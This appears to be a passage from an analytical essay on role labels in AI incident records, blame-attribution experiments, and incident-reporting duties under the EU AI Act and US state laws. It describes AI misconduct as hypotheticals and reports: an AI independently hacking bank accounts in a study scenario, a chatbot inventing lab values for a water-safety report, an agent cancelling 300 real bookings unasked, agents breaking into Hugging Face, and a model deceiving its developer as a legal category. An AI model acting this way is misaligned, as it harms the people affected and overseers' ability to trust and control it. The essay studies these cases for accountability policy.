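To isolate the effect of labels, a researcher has to change only the coding of the same records, as in the invented example; isolating the effect of coverage requires changing the sources while keeping the coding fixed. Neither test measures the rate of harm per use, which requires knowing how often people used a system without incident.

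The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that incidents associated with OpenAI increased dramatically in 2023, after the public launch of ChatGPT. Many more people were using the company's products, reporters had a new reason to write about them, and editors had a familiar name to put in the developer field. The count could have risen even if each conversation with ChatGPT had become safer. The AI Incident Database has no usage figures to check this against.

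## Do role labels skew the lessons drawn for policy?

Regulators, managers and journalists read incident records to decide what should change. Critics of role labels worry that when an editor lists an employee as the deployer, readers will blame the employee more than they otherwise would, and will therefore favour training or discipline over changes to the product or the employer's procedures.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether developer and deployer labels in AI incident records change whom readers blame and what they think should happen next. Researchers could easily test this by showing two groups the same description with different role fields and comparing their answers. The nearest evidence comes from studies of accident descriptions, mock juries and traffic news, each of which covers only part of the question.

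### Does wording change blame?

*How much for a transitive?* (Fausey and Boroditsky, 2010) compared two ways of describing the same accident. In the first study, 236 Stanford students read about Mrs Smith, whose napkin touched a candle and started a restaurant fire. About half read sentences with her as the subject, such as "she toppled the candle", while the others read that "the candle toppled". The students rated her blame from 1 to 7 and decided how much of the $1,500 damage she should pay.

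In the second study, another 179 students learned that a review panel had rated her blame as low, medium or high, and then set the payment. In the third, 589 people online judged Justin Timberlake's part in the 2004 Super Bowl show, in which some of Janet Jackson's costume came off on live television.

| Judgement | Person is the subject | Person is not the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Mrs Smith's blame (1 to 7) | 4.83 | 4.01 |
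| Her payment | $935 | $689 |
| Her payment, after a panel's rating | $731 | $578 |
| Timberlake's share of the blame | 39% | 30% |
| His fine | $88,818 | $57,989 |

The wording made a difference even to people who watched the video of the Super Bowl incident. Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić (2022), in *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame*, repeated the first two studies and got the same results with English speakers in the United States. Among Croatian students, the wording had a smaller effect on blame and none on the payment. The effect may therefore be weaker for people who read about an incident in a language other than English.

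In the second study, the panel's rating affected the payments far more than the wording did. Students set an average payment of $426 when the panel had rated Mrs Smith's blame as low and $974 when it had rated it as high, a gap more than three times the $153 difference that the wording made. If readers of incident records behave similarly, a clear statement of what a court found would influence them more than the choice of role label. Most records have no such finding, so their wording could matter more.

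It is also unclear whether the AI Incident Database's wording would lead readers to blame the people involved more or less. In the generated sentence for Mata v. Avianca, the AI system "harmed" people and the lawyers only "deployed" it. By analogy with Mrs Smith's candle, readers might blame the lawyers less than if the sentence began "Two lawyers filed invented cases". The analogy is loose, though, because Fausey and Boroditsky changed several verbs in a story about one person, while a role field is just a name under a heading. Anyone who opens the record can also read the attached news reports.

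Observing a link between labels and blame in real readers would not prove that the labels caused the blame, because editors tend to name the party that the evidence points to. Fausey and Boroditsky faced a similar problem with historical records from London's central criminal court, where 76% of cases containing "broke it" ended in a guilty verdict, compared with 70% of those containing "it broke". As they point out, people may have used the stronger phrase when the defendant was more clearly guilty.

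### Blame when an AI system is involved

Role fields also affect how many parties a reader considers. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies that used variations on one story. In the basic version, a user asks an AI system to make money and the system decides by itself to hack bank accounts. Participants rated each party on its own scale from 0 to 100, so they could blame one party more without blaming another less.

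One version of the story split the AI system into a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. The user made the same request, but the average blame for the user fell from 50 to 28. Another version added a developer who had skipped security tests. Participants again blamed the user less, while their ratings of the AI stayed about the same. Both changes had much less effect when the user had explicitly told the system to hack the accounts.

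If this carries over to incident records, a long list of developers and implicated systems could make a careless user look less responsible, even though the user's entry is the same. But these studies did not isolate the effect of labels. The developer's skipped tests were a new fact, and the user in that version also left the system unsupervised. Carro and Lagnado also recruited separate groups for the different studies, so differences between participants could explain some of the change.

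The available categories also matter. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors and divide the fault for accidents involving generative AI among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the system and the system itself. Just over a third gave the AI system some of the fault in at least one accident. The researchers then told all the participants that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

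One participant first gave 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. The second time, when the AI system was no longer on the list, the participant gave 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user. The company's share fell even though the AI system belonged to the company.

This participant's answer was more extreme than most. In 73% of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI system, participants moved some of its share to the victim or the user. Often they had scaled up everyone else's share to cover what the AI system had held. After allowing for that, Nguyen and colleagues still found a shift towards the victim or user in 27% of judgements. They had no comparison group that divided the fault twice without the new instruction, so some of the shift may only reflect participants changing their minds.

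The AI Incident Database lists systems separately from people and organisations, so a reader who blames the chatbot has to decide whether to hold the developer or the deployer responsible. In the mock trials, "deployer" meant the company that offered the AI system, but in the database it can mean the employee who typed the question, so a reader could end up blaming that employee for what the chatbot did.

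Other experiments have mixed results. In Carro and Lagnado's basic story, participants blamed the AI system much more than the user (78 against 45). By contrast, *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports that when a person and an AI system shared responsibility for an error, people shifted it onto the person, even when they were that person and had done nothing wrong. *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* describes an experiment with 1,802 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore. Personalising the chatbot to the user mostly made no significant difference to how much people blamed the user for harmful output.

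The disagreement probably comes partly from the stories, since it matters whether the person or the machine made the harmful decision. An editor trying to correct for readers' bias would not know which way to adjust.

### From blame to remedy

The closest test of the whole chain concerns road crashes. In *Does news coverage of traffic crashes affect perceived blame and preferred solutions?*, Goddard, Ralph and colleagues (2019) randomly gave 999 people one of three versions of a news story about a crash involving a pedestrian. One version focused on the pedestrian and another on the driver. The third added crash statistics and a description of the road (Hannigan, 2021, *News coverage affects perceived blame in traffic crashes*).

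Readers of the driver-focused story blamed the driver more and the pedestrian less. Readers of the third version put more blame on other factors, such as the road. They also gave more support to pedestrian infrastructure, enforcement and lower speeds, and less to an education campaign, according to an excerpt from the paper in Streetsblog USA's *Hey, Reporters, Stop Blaming Crashes on the Victims* (2019).

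The experiment shows that changes to a short account can alter both blame and preferred remedies. It does not show that the change in blame caused the change in remedies. The third version also contained information that the other two lacked, and anyone who learns that a road is dangerous has good reason to want a safer one. For AI incidents, adding a sentence about similar errors at other firms might therefore affect readers' conclusions more than replacing the word "deployer" with "user".

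Professional investigators may be open to a similar influence. In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) examined eight accident investigation manuals. Each manual rests on an accident model, a set of assumptions about how accidents happen and which factors matter. All eight manuals used what the researchers call complex linear models, and they generally covered people, technology, organisation and information.

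The researchers concluded that the causes investigators find reflect the assumptions in their manual, and that organisations typically set out to fix those causes. However, they studied manuals and did not compare teams using different manuals to investigate the same accident, so the size of the effect is unknown.

The role fields in an AI incident record reflect a simple model of an accident, in which someone built a system, someone used it and someone was harmed. Filling in these fields gives an editor a reason to look for names, but no particular reason to find out whether anyone was supposed to review the work.

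An accident's causes also determine its remedies less closely than the 2009 study suggests. *What you find is not always what you fix* (Lundberg et al., 2010) looks at how considerations other than causes decide which remedies investigators recommend. Earlier research had identified cognitive and political biases. An employer might choose a training course because it is cheap and quick to arrange, whatever the incident record contains. In that case, better labels would change policy less than critics of the labels hope.

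Labels can also lead an unbiased reader to a poor remedy. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) describes six ways AI leads to harm, drawing on more than 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database. Hoffmann separates "harm by design", where the developer intends the harm, from "AI misuse", where only the user does, because the two need different remedies. Banning certain systems could deal with the first, for example, but would be a crude response to someone who abuses a general chatbot. Hoffmann accepts that outsiders often cannot tell the two apart because they do not know which model was involved.

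Hoffmann and the database's editors use "deployer" differently. For ChatGPT, Hoffmann counts OpenAI as both developer and deployer, and the people who type into the chatbot as users. The editors call those people deployers. A legislator who sees in the database that deployers cause many false court filings, and reads "deployer" in Hoffmann's sense, might write rules for chatbot companies based on cases about careless lawyers. Such rules might still be a good idea, but the database's count would be poor evidence for them.

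### What happened to the 94% figure

American road safety shows how people use a label over many years. Between 2005 and 2007, researchers working for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) visited the scenes of 5,470 crashes. For each crash, they normally recorded a single "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event that led to the first impact. The critical reason is often the last failure in a chain. According to NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015), the researchers assigned it to the driver in an estimated 94% of crashes, to the vehicle in 2% and to the environment in 2%. In the rest, the reason was unknown.

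The same two-page summary warns readers not to treat the critical reason as the cause of a crash or as a finding of fault. The survey focused on the driver's role. The researchers did not inspect vehicles in detail, so the vehicle faults they recorded were mostly ones they could see from outside, such as tyre problems.

Officials often left the warning out. *The 94% Error* (2020), published by Streetsblog USA, which campaigns for safer streets, collected many examples. Elaine Chao, then Transportation Secretary, said on television in 2018 that "94 percent of accidents occur because of human error". Transport agencies in Ohio and Utah used the figure to promote automated vehicles, as did NHTSA on its website, even though it had written the warning.

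In Maine, members of the public cited the figure to argue against compulsory vehicle inspections. One attached the 2015 summary to written testimony and claimed that drivers cause 94% of accidents and mechanical failure only 2%. The survey is weak evidence for that argument, because the researchers would usually have missed a hidden mechanical fault. NHTSA's reissued version, *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2018), repeated the warning in its opening summary and added a section on the survey's limits. A later witness attached this version but still wrote that accidents were "due to the driver", and also got the number wrong, giving it as 96%.

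In January 2022 Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, called for an end to the claim. She argued that it "relieves everybody else of responsibility they have for improving safety", TTNews' *NTSB’s Homendy Calls DOT’s Serious Crash Stat Misleading* reported. NHTSA said it would change the wording on its website.

Some officials defended their use of the figure. Patrick McKenna, who ran Missouri's transport department, told Streetsblog USA that the aim was to stress everyone's part in preventing deaths, not to assign fault. It is also sensible to argue that if a driver's mistake is the last event leading to most crashes, technology that prevents such mistakes could prevent many crashes.

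But changes that don't address the last failure can also prevent deaths. Streetsblog USA describes an imaginary driver who takes a wide corner too fast at night and kills someone on a badly lit crossing. A tighter corner and better lighting might have saved the pedestrian even if the driver still failed to give way. The critical reason would be the driver's error with or without those changes, so the label could be accurate and still not identify the remedy that worked.

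Safety campaigners used the figure to urge drivers to take more care, while others used it to argue for replacing drivers with software, so it did not determine any one remedy. These examples don't prove that the figure changed any law, but they do suggest that a warning printed beside a label offers limited protection. The AI Incident Database's equivalent warning is the word "alleged", which anyone who turns its records into a chart can easily drop. The database's editors can list several deployers, which gives it one advantage over the road survey, whose researchers normally had to choose one critical reason.

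### One false report, four responses

In an invented case, an analyst at an engineering consultancy must file a monthly report on a town's drinking water. The analyst is behind schedule and asks a general chatbot to write the report from the laboratory results. Two results are missing, and the chatbot fills the gaps with normal-looking values. The analyst files the report without checking it against the laboratory's sheets, and the town uses a contaminated well for another week. A local newspaper reports that an analyst "used AI". The editor of an incident record lists the chatbot's maker as the developer and the analyst as the deployer, and finds nothing about the consultancy's rules.

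The best argument for disciplining and training the analyst is that the analyst had a clear duty and an easy way to meet it. Whoever files a safety report vouches for its contents, whether those came from a chatbot, a colleague or a spreadsheet, and checking two numbers would have taken minutes. If nothing happens to people who skip the check, others will skip it too.

Training would have prevented the event if the analyst did not know that chatbots invent data. If the analyst knew but was short of time, more training would probably have changed little. Discipline would come too late to prevent this event, although the prospect of it might have made the analyst more careful. To tell which explanation is right, a reader of the record would need to know what training the analyst had received, whether the laboratory's sheets were available, and how much time the analyst had.

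Policy should require the consultancy to supervise, because it set the deadline and decided how many people would see the report before it went out. A second reader can catch a false number from any source, including a human typing error. The analyst may leave next year, but a review procedure would also protect the town from the next analyst's mistakes.

A review would have caught the invented values only if the reviewer had compared the report with the laboratory's results. A manager reading for style would have missed them because they looked normal. Sullivan & Cromwell had an AI policy and a secondary review, but its false citations still reached the court. A record that notes only "no supervision" would therefore be too vague. It would need to state who was meant to review the report, what that person could see and whether the review took place.

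A policy could require the developer to change the product. One change would reach every customer, whereas thousands of employers would each have to write and enforce their own rules. The developer is also best placed to know how often the chatbot fills gaps with invented values. The developer could make the chatbot leave missing results blank, or mark any number that isn't in the documents the user supplied.

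If the chatbot had left missing results blank, the analyst would have had to fill them in, which would very likely have prevented this event. A general notice that the chatbot can make mistakes probably would not have, since the analyst may have seen one already. The evidence for leaving blanks is the hardest to get from a newspaper, because it includes the product's name and version, the analyst's instructions and the chatbot's answer. If the analyst had asked for "typical values" where results were missing, the chatbot would have been following instructions, and the case for changing it would be much weaker.

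**Incident reports should record causes without blame.** Perhaps a colleague at the consultancy had caught the chatbot inventing a reading a month earlier and kept quiet to avoid trouble. A reporting system that promised not to punish anyone might have revealed that near miss before any harm was done. Aviation relies partly on such systems. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), the US Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for pilots, air traffic controllers, technicians and other staff.

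Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine safety-critical American industries, including nuclear power and medicine. They distinguish systems for learning, which help people prevent future incidents, from systems for accountability, which make someone answer for past ones. One system could in theory do both, but they found this is rare in practice, because people who expect a fine are less likely to report themselves. They suggest that a government with both aims may need separate systems.

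A blame-free report would have prevented the false water report only if someone had received it, understood it and changed the chatbot or the consultancy's procedures in time. The record would have to include earlier near misses and what people did about them. Blame-free reporting also offers nothing to the people who drank the water, so it cannot replace the other three responses.

The AI Incident Database is not a blame-free system in this sense. Its editors work from public sources, often name the parties, and cannot promise confidentiality for information that is already public. Wei and Heim note that such databases are usually meant for learning but often lack the information it requires. They also doubt that databases alone do much for accountability beyond making the public aware of harm.

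The invented record names the analyst and the chatbot's maker, so it draws attention to the first and third responses, but it offers no evidence against the other two. The record omits the consultancy because the newspaper did not mention the firm's rules, and it omits earlier near misses because nobody reported them.

### Crumple zones and many hands

Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the way the human operator nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, even if that person had little control over what happened. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, blaming the operator protects the technology and the organisations behind it. Nguyen and colleagues connect this idea with the shift of blame towards users and victims in their mock trials.

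The deployer label would be the same whether or not the water analyst was in a crumple zone, and the record lacks the facts needed to tell. The description would fit well if the consultancy had insisted on the chatbot, set an impossible deadline and kept the raw results in a system the analyst could not open, but badly if the analyst had chosen the tool and had the laboratory's sheets at hand.

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, raised almost the opposite worry in her work on the "problem of many hands" in computing. When many people contribute to a system, each may have played too small a part, or known too little, to seem blameworthy, so everyone can point to someone else and nobody answers for the harm. A deployer field that lists several names without distinguishing between them, like the one in the Sullivan & Cromwell record, could add to this problem.

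An obvious fix for a crumple zone is to name more of the people and organisations involved, but this can excuse someone who had a clear duty to check. The analyst could say that the developer's product was faulty, the consultancy was understaffed and everybody else used the chatbot too. Even if all of that were true, the analyst would still have filed a safety report without checking it.

Carro and Lagnado's results give this objection some support. When the user had asked only for money and had not chosen the illegal means, participants rated the user lower if the story included a developer or a second AI component. The extra parties made much less difference when the user had ordered the crime. A careless professional falls somewhere between these two users, because they intend no harm but have a specific duty to prevent it. None of the five studies included such a person.

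Still, the objection supports describing duties clearly, not leaving other parties out. One party's accountability does not reduce another's, so a consultancy's failure to review a report does not excuse the analyst's failure to check it. Judge Castel made two lawyers and their firm jointly liable for one penalty. The Utah court knew that a clerk had used ChatGPT and that the firm had no AI policy, but it still required the lawyer who signed to pay the other side's fees.

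Readers may be able to make the same distinctions if they have the facts. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* notes that people's judgements of responsibility may reflect someone's authority, duties and chances to prevent an error, as well as their part in causing it. A role label gives little information about these. The description of the water incident could include this information in two sentences, stating that the analyst had the laboratory's results and was required to check them, and that the consultancy had no second review.

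## Do the roles in incident records match the roles in law?

In the invented water case, the analyst's job required them to check the report. AI laws add duties of their own. The most detailed of these laws, the European Union's AI Act, also has a role called "deployer", but it is narrower than the one in the AI Incident Database. Someone whom an editor correctly lists as a deployer may have no duties under the Act, and the organisation that does have them may be missing from the record.

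### Provider and deployer in the EU AI Act

Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer is a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except in a personal, non-professional activity. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI but did not change these definitions. Both appear in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the text by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

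OpenAI is the provider of ChatGPT and also its developer in the database, so these two labels often coincide. They come apart when an organisation pays someone else to build a system. If a city council hires a software firm to make a chatbot and launches it under the council's name, the council is the provider. An editor would list the software firm as the developer and the council as the deployer. (The council is a deployer in law too, since one organisation can hold both roles.)

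The second definition depends mainly on the phrase "under its authority". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain authority as taking responsibility for the decision to deploy a system and for how it is used. Technical control isn't necessary. An employer that lets its staff draft letters with ChatGPT has authority in this sense, even though it can't alter the model.

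According to the same guidelines, employees acting under their employer's instructions and control are not separate deployers, and a company remains the deployer when freelancers operate a system on its behalf. But a company that commissions an advertisement, with no say in whether or how the agency uses AI, is not a deployer. By that reasoning, India's examination board would not be the deployer of Gemini in the COEMPT case unless it had some say in the engineers' use of it. The database still lists the board as a deployer because the record has one deployer field for two systems.

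"Responsibility" is as ambiguous here as in the database's old definition. The Commission seems to mean being in charge of the decision, since it goes on to ask in its guidelines who decided what the system was for and how to use it.

The exclusion for personal use is easier to apply. Any activity that regularly brings a person an economic benefit counts as professional, as does freelance work. For example, according to the Commission's question-and-answer page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, making deepfakes and posting them on social media is personal use unless the person regularly earns money from it.

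None of this guidance is binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission wrote the guidelines for the transparency rules in Article 50, although the definitions apply to the whole Act.

### Four users of the same chatbot

The table applies both definitions to four people who each use a general chatbot. The legal column follows the Commission's guidelines where they cover the case.

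| User | Deployer under the AI Act | Deployer in the AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|
| Employee using a chatbot that the employer approved | The employer | The employee, the employer or both |
| Employee doing work through a private account | Unsettled | The employee; the employer only if a source shows that it authorised the use |
| Self-employed lawyer preparing a client's case | The lawyer | The lawyer |
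| Student doing homework | Not the student | The student |

The two systems agree only on the self-employed lawyer. They disagree most clearly about the student, because the Commission names homework as an example of personal use, while the database's definition has no such exclusion. The litigant in Manchester who relied on ChatGPT without a lawyer would probably be outside the Act's definition as well, at least if the dispute had nothing to do with a business. (The Act doesn't apply in England or the United States, so applying it to the cases in this way only tests the definitions.)

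The hardest case is an employee who uses a private account for work. One could argue that the employer is the deployer, because the work is done for its benefit and because it could otherwise avoid its duties by never adopting a policy. The guidelines extend a professional deployer's transparency obligations to use "on behalf or under the authority" of that deployer.

But an employer that didn't know about the account, or that had banned the chatbot, did not decide to use it. In either case the employee was not following instructions, so the guidelines' reason for not treating employees as separate deployers doesn't apply. The use wasn't personal either, since the employee was at work. On this reading the employee is the deployer, and a junior clerk would have the same duty as a company to label deepfakes.

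The second reading fits the wording better where the employer had banned the tool. Where managers knew about the account and let it continue, they had arguably decided to allow it, so the employer looks like the deployer. A firm that had never considered the question, like the one in the Utah case, falls somewhere in between, and the guidelines don't discuss this situation.

Under Article 4, as amended, deployers must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they needn't guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. A firm that had never adopted AI could argue that it wasn't a deployer and so didn't have this duty. If that argument succeeded, the firms that most needed training wouldn't have to provide it.

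A researcher can't settle such cases from role labels. If Sullivan & Cromwell's lawyers had used an approved tool, the deployer under the EU definition would be the firm and not Andrew Dietderich, the partner whom the database also lists. For Zachariah Crabill, the answer depends on whether Baker Law Group had allowed ChatGPT, and the record of his case does not show whether it had.

### A pupil and a banned app

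The deepfake case at Westfield High School shows that incident records and the law can focus on parties at opposite ends of the supply chain. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, added a ban on AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

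A provider breaks the ban by offering a system that is intended to make such images, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly makes them and lacks reasonable safeguards. The ban also covers use, but Article 2(10) exempts individuals from deployers' obligations when their activity is purely personal.

If the Westfield events happened in the EU today, the Act would therefore apply to whoever supplied the Clothoff app but probably not to the boys, whom the database's record lists as the deployer. The boys' conduct could still be illegal, because the Act expressly allows for prosecution under criminal law and for victims' remedies under national law.

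### When a deployer becomes a provider

Under Article 25 of the 2024 Act, a deployer takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a "high-risk" system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The high-risk category includes many uses in recruitment, education and medical devices.

The last of these matters most for general tools. Suppose a company sets up a general chatbot to rank job applicants. The Act defines a system's intended purpose by what its provider wrote in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. If those materials don't present it as a recruitment tool, the company has arguably changed the chatbot's intended purpose and become the provider of a high-risk system.

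What counts as a change is less clear. A recruiter who pastes two CVs into the chatbot and asks which is better has used it for recruitment but has hardly modified it. A permanent set-up with stored instructions and a link to the company's applicant files looks much more like a new system. The amended Act directs the Commission to write guidelines on Article 25, which could settle the question.

An incident record would most likely still list the company as a deployer, because it chose and used the chatbot without building it. A researcher who assumed that "developer" means "provider" would then assign the provider's legal duties to the wrong company. Under Article 25, the original provider is no longer the provider of that system, but it must help the new provider with information unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. The Digital Omnibus made breaches of this duty punishable by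 a fine.

### Who reports a serious incident, and from when?

A "serious incident" under the Act must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The word "indirectly" means that an event can still count as a serious incident when a person's carelessness came between the AI system and the harm. Near misses don't count as serious incidents, although the AI Incident Database accepts them.

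Under Article 26 of the 2024 Act, a deployer that identifies a serious incident with a high-risk system must immediately tell the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the national market surveillance authority. If the deployer can't reach the provider, the provider's reporting rules apply to the deployer.

Article 73 requires the provider to report to the authority in the country where the incident occurred. Sidhu and colleagues summarise the deadlines: normally 15 days, but 10 for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Since the amendments, a provider whose high-risk system runs on a model from the same corporate group usually reports to the EU's AI Office. Exceptions include systems for critical infrastructure and the administration of justice.

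The amendments also moved some of the dates:

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Definitions of provider and deployer; AI literacy | 2 February 2025 |
| Transparency (Article 50); providers' incident reports (Article 73) | 2 August 2026 |
| Articles 25 and 26, for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 25 and 26, for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

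*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026) points out that Article 73 already applies, while the main requirements for high-risk systems do not yet. It is doubtful whether any provider currently has to report under Article 73, because the EU also postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk. Article 111 also exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before the postponed dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. This exemption covers every high-risk system in use today, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

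Lawmakers postponed three sections of the Act by name but did not change the date for incident reports, which suggests they wanted some reports before the end of 2027. Still, the wording of Article 111 would give a provider fined for not reporting in 2026 a strong defence.

The European Commission's guidance doesn't yet resolve the matter. Its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced a draft in September 2025. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but none appears to have come out by early December 2026. The draft also predates the new timetable.

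Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty under Article 55 to report serious incidents to the AI Office, whether or not anyone used the model for a high-risk purpose. Even so, the reporting rules may not cover every major event. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the July 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be.

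For ordinary misuse of a chatbot, the high-risk condition in Article 73 excludes more cases than the definition of harm does. A lawyer's false citation meets neither requirement, and the high-risk category for legal research covers only tools meant for judges, not lawyers. In the case of the invented water report, the harm would have been serious enough if people had died from drinking the contaminated water. But a general chatbot doesn't become high-risk because an analyst writes a report with it, so its maker would probably not have to report the deaths under Article 73. The consultancy would have to report them only if it had itself turned the chatbot into a high-risk system.

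### Reporting under American state laws

Perez (2026) notes in *The Law of Stop* that American states' AI statutes mostly impose duties to report, assess or disclose. Two of the best known, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require the companies that develop frontier models to report incidents. SB 53 defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. An employer, school or individual who uses such a model has no duty to report under either law.

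California's law covers four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes to or theft of them, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's deception of its own developer, outside a test designed to provoke it, that materially increases catastrophic risk

The developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

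This list can cover some user misuse. If someone killed dozens of people with a weapon built with a frontier model's help, that could count as harm from a catastrophic risk. But the threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so cases like those at law firms and schools would fall far below it. A developer may have to report an incident in the deception category before anyone is hurt and with no careless user involved, but the same incident might not qualify for the AI Incident Database.

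The final text of New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition of an incident. An earlier version tied incidents to very large harms, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries. The Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

Colorado's 2024 AI law is closer to the EU model because it gives separate duties to "developers" and "deployers" of high-risk systems. Both must notify the state's attorney general within 90 days of learning that a system has caused algorithmic discrimination. The law covers decisions with serious effects on people's lives, such as those on jobs, loans and housing. In 2025 legislators postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026 and kept debating whether to rewrite it, so the version now in force may differ from the original text described here.

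| Regime | Who must report? | Misuse it would normally miss |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | False citations; private deepfakes; harm from a general chatbot outside high-risk uses |
| EU, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Users' errors that do no serious harm |
| California and New York | Developers of frontier models | Almost everything that goes wrong at work or school |
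| Colorado, 2024 text | Developers and deployers of high-risk systems | False citations, leaks and deepfakes, which involve no discriminatory decision |

These regimes probably wouldn't produce reports on Mata v. Avianca, Crabill's motion or the Utah brief. That may be reasonable, because a regulator that received a report of every invented citation might overlook the few incidents that called for urgent action. But official reports can't replace a public database for research on misuse of general tools, because a low count from law firms would show only that the law didn't require them to report.

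### Duties outside AI law

The people in these cases answered for what they did under rules much older than AI laws. Judge Castel sanctioned Schwartz, LoDuca and their firm without needing to decide who had deployed ChatGPT. The Utah court's rule on signatures would have applied equally if the clerk had made up "Royer v. Nelson" without a chatbot. Crabill was suspended under Colorado's professional discipline system before the state had passed its AI law.

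Professional rules specify who must check what, but they apply only to members of the profession. A disciplinary judge can suspend a lawyer but can't order a software company to change its product, and may also lack authority over an unlicensed clerk.

When an employee's use of a private account makes it unclear who the deployer is under the AI Act, employment law often still settles who is liable. In many legal systems, an employer must compensate outsiders for wrongs that its staff commit in the course of their work, sometimes even when the employee broke an internal rule. A client could therefore have a claim against a firm that had banned the chatbot, regardless of who its deployer was. The ban matters much more between the employer and the employee, because it helps determine whether dismissal is fair.

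Schools have their own rules on cheating and on how students treat each other. A student who hands in a chatbot's essay is not a deployer under the AI Act, but can still fail the assignment. After the Westfield images were discovered, one accused student was suspended, which did not require establishing who had developed or deployed the app. School discipline is harder to use when the conduct takes place outside school, and the details usually stay private, so a public record may never show what happened.

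Data protection law is the most useful comparison because it also assigns roles. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the "controller" decides why and how to process personal data, and a "processor" handles the data on the controller's behalf. A processor that goes beyond its instructions and makes those decisions itself counts as a controller for that processing. The AI Act leaves these rules in place.

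Suppose a European examination board hired a company like COEMPT to run its marking portal, and the company's engineers sent pupils' details to Gemini without permission. The board would be the controller for the marking, and the company could become the controller for the transfer to Gemini. A single list of deployers can't show that each role applies to a particular use of the data. If the transfer was a personal data breach, the responsible controller would normally have 72 hours from learning of it to notify the regulator, unless the breach was unlikely to put anyone at risk.

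## Who is the deployer when an AI agent acts for an organisation?

In most of the incidents discussed so far, a person could have checked the AI system's output before it caused harm. Schwartz could have looked up the fake cases before LoDuca filed them, and the water analyst could have checked two numbers against the laboratory's sheets. An AI agent can take the harmful step itself, before anyone has a chance to check.

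Suppose a hotel group uses an AI agent to manage its reservations. One company supplies the language model, and another builds the agent product around it. The group's head office buys the product, and its IT manager gives the agent permission to change bookings. A clerk then asks the agent to remove duplicate entries. The agent treats guests with the same surname as duplicates and cancels 300 real bookings. Nobody asked it to cancel those bookings, and the clerk learns of the error when the first affected guests arrive.

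Almost everyone in this story could be a deployer under the AI Incident Database's definition. Head office selected the system, the IT manager implemented and authorised it, and the clerk intentionally used it. The product company arguably operated it if the agent ran on its servers, and so did the model company if the model ran on its own. (The EU's narrower definition would point to the hotel group alone, because the manager and the clerk were acting under its authority.)

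In a chatbot incident, an editor can usually start from the person who relied on the chatbot's answer. Here, the clerk gave the instruction but didn't want the cancellations or know about them. The IT manager, who made the cancellations possible, may never have typed anything to the agent.

### When does a system count as an agent?

Atherton and McGregor reserve the label "AI agent systems" for cases where sources show that a system carried out several steps with real consequences, using tools, permissions, delegated authority or other systems. The hotel's agent qualifies because it searched the bookings, matched names and cancelled reservations. A chatbot that gives a guest the wrong cancellation policy does not qualify, even if it has access to a tool such as web search. Editors should also ignore the word "agent" in a company's marketing and describe the authority the system exercised,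 such as deleting files, sending messages or starting transactions.

The test sets no minimum level of independence, so a system that carries out its user's detailed plan can count as an agent as easily as one that picks its own targets. It also includes no guidance for editors on choosing the deployer. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* page lists incidents ranging from a cyber-espionage campaign to an agent that reportedly removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list.

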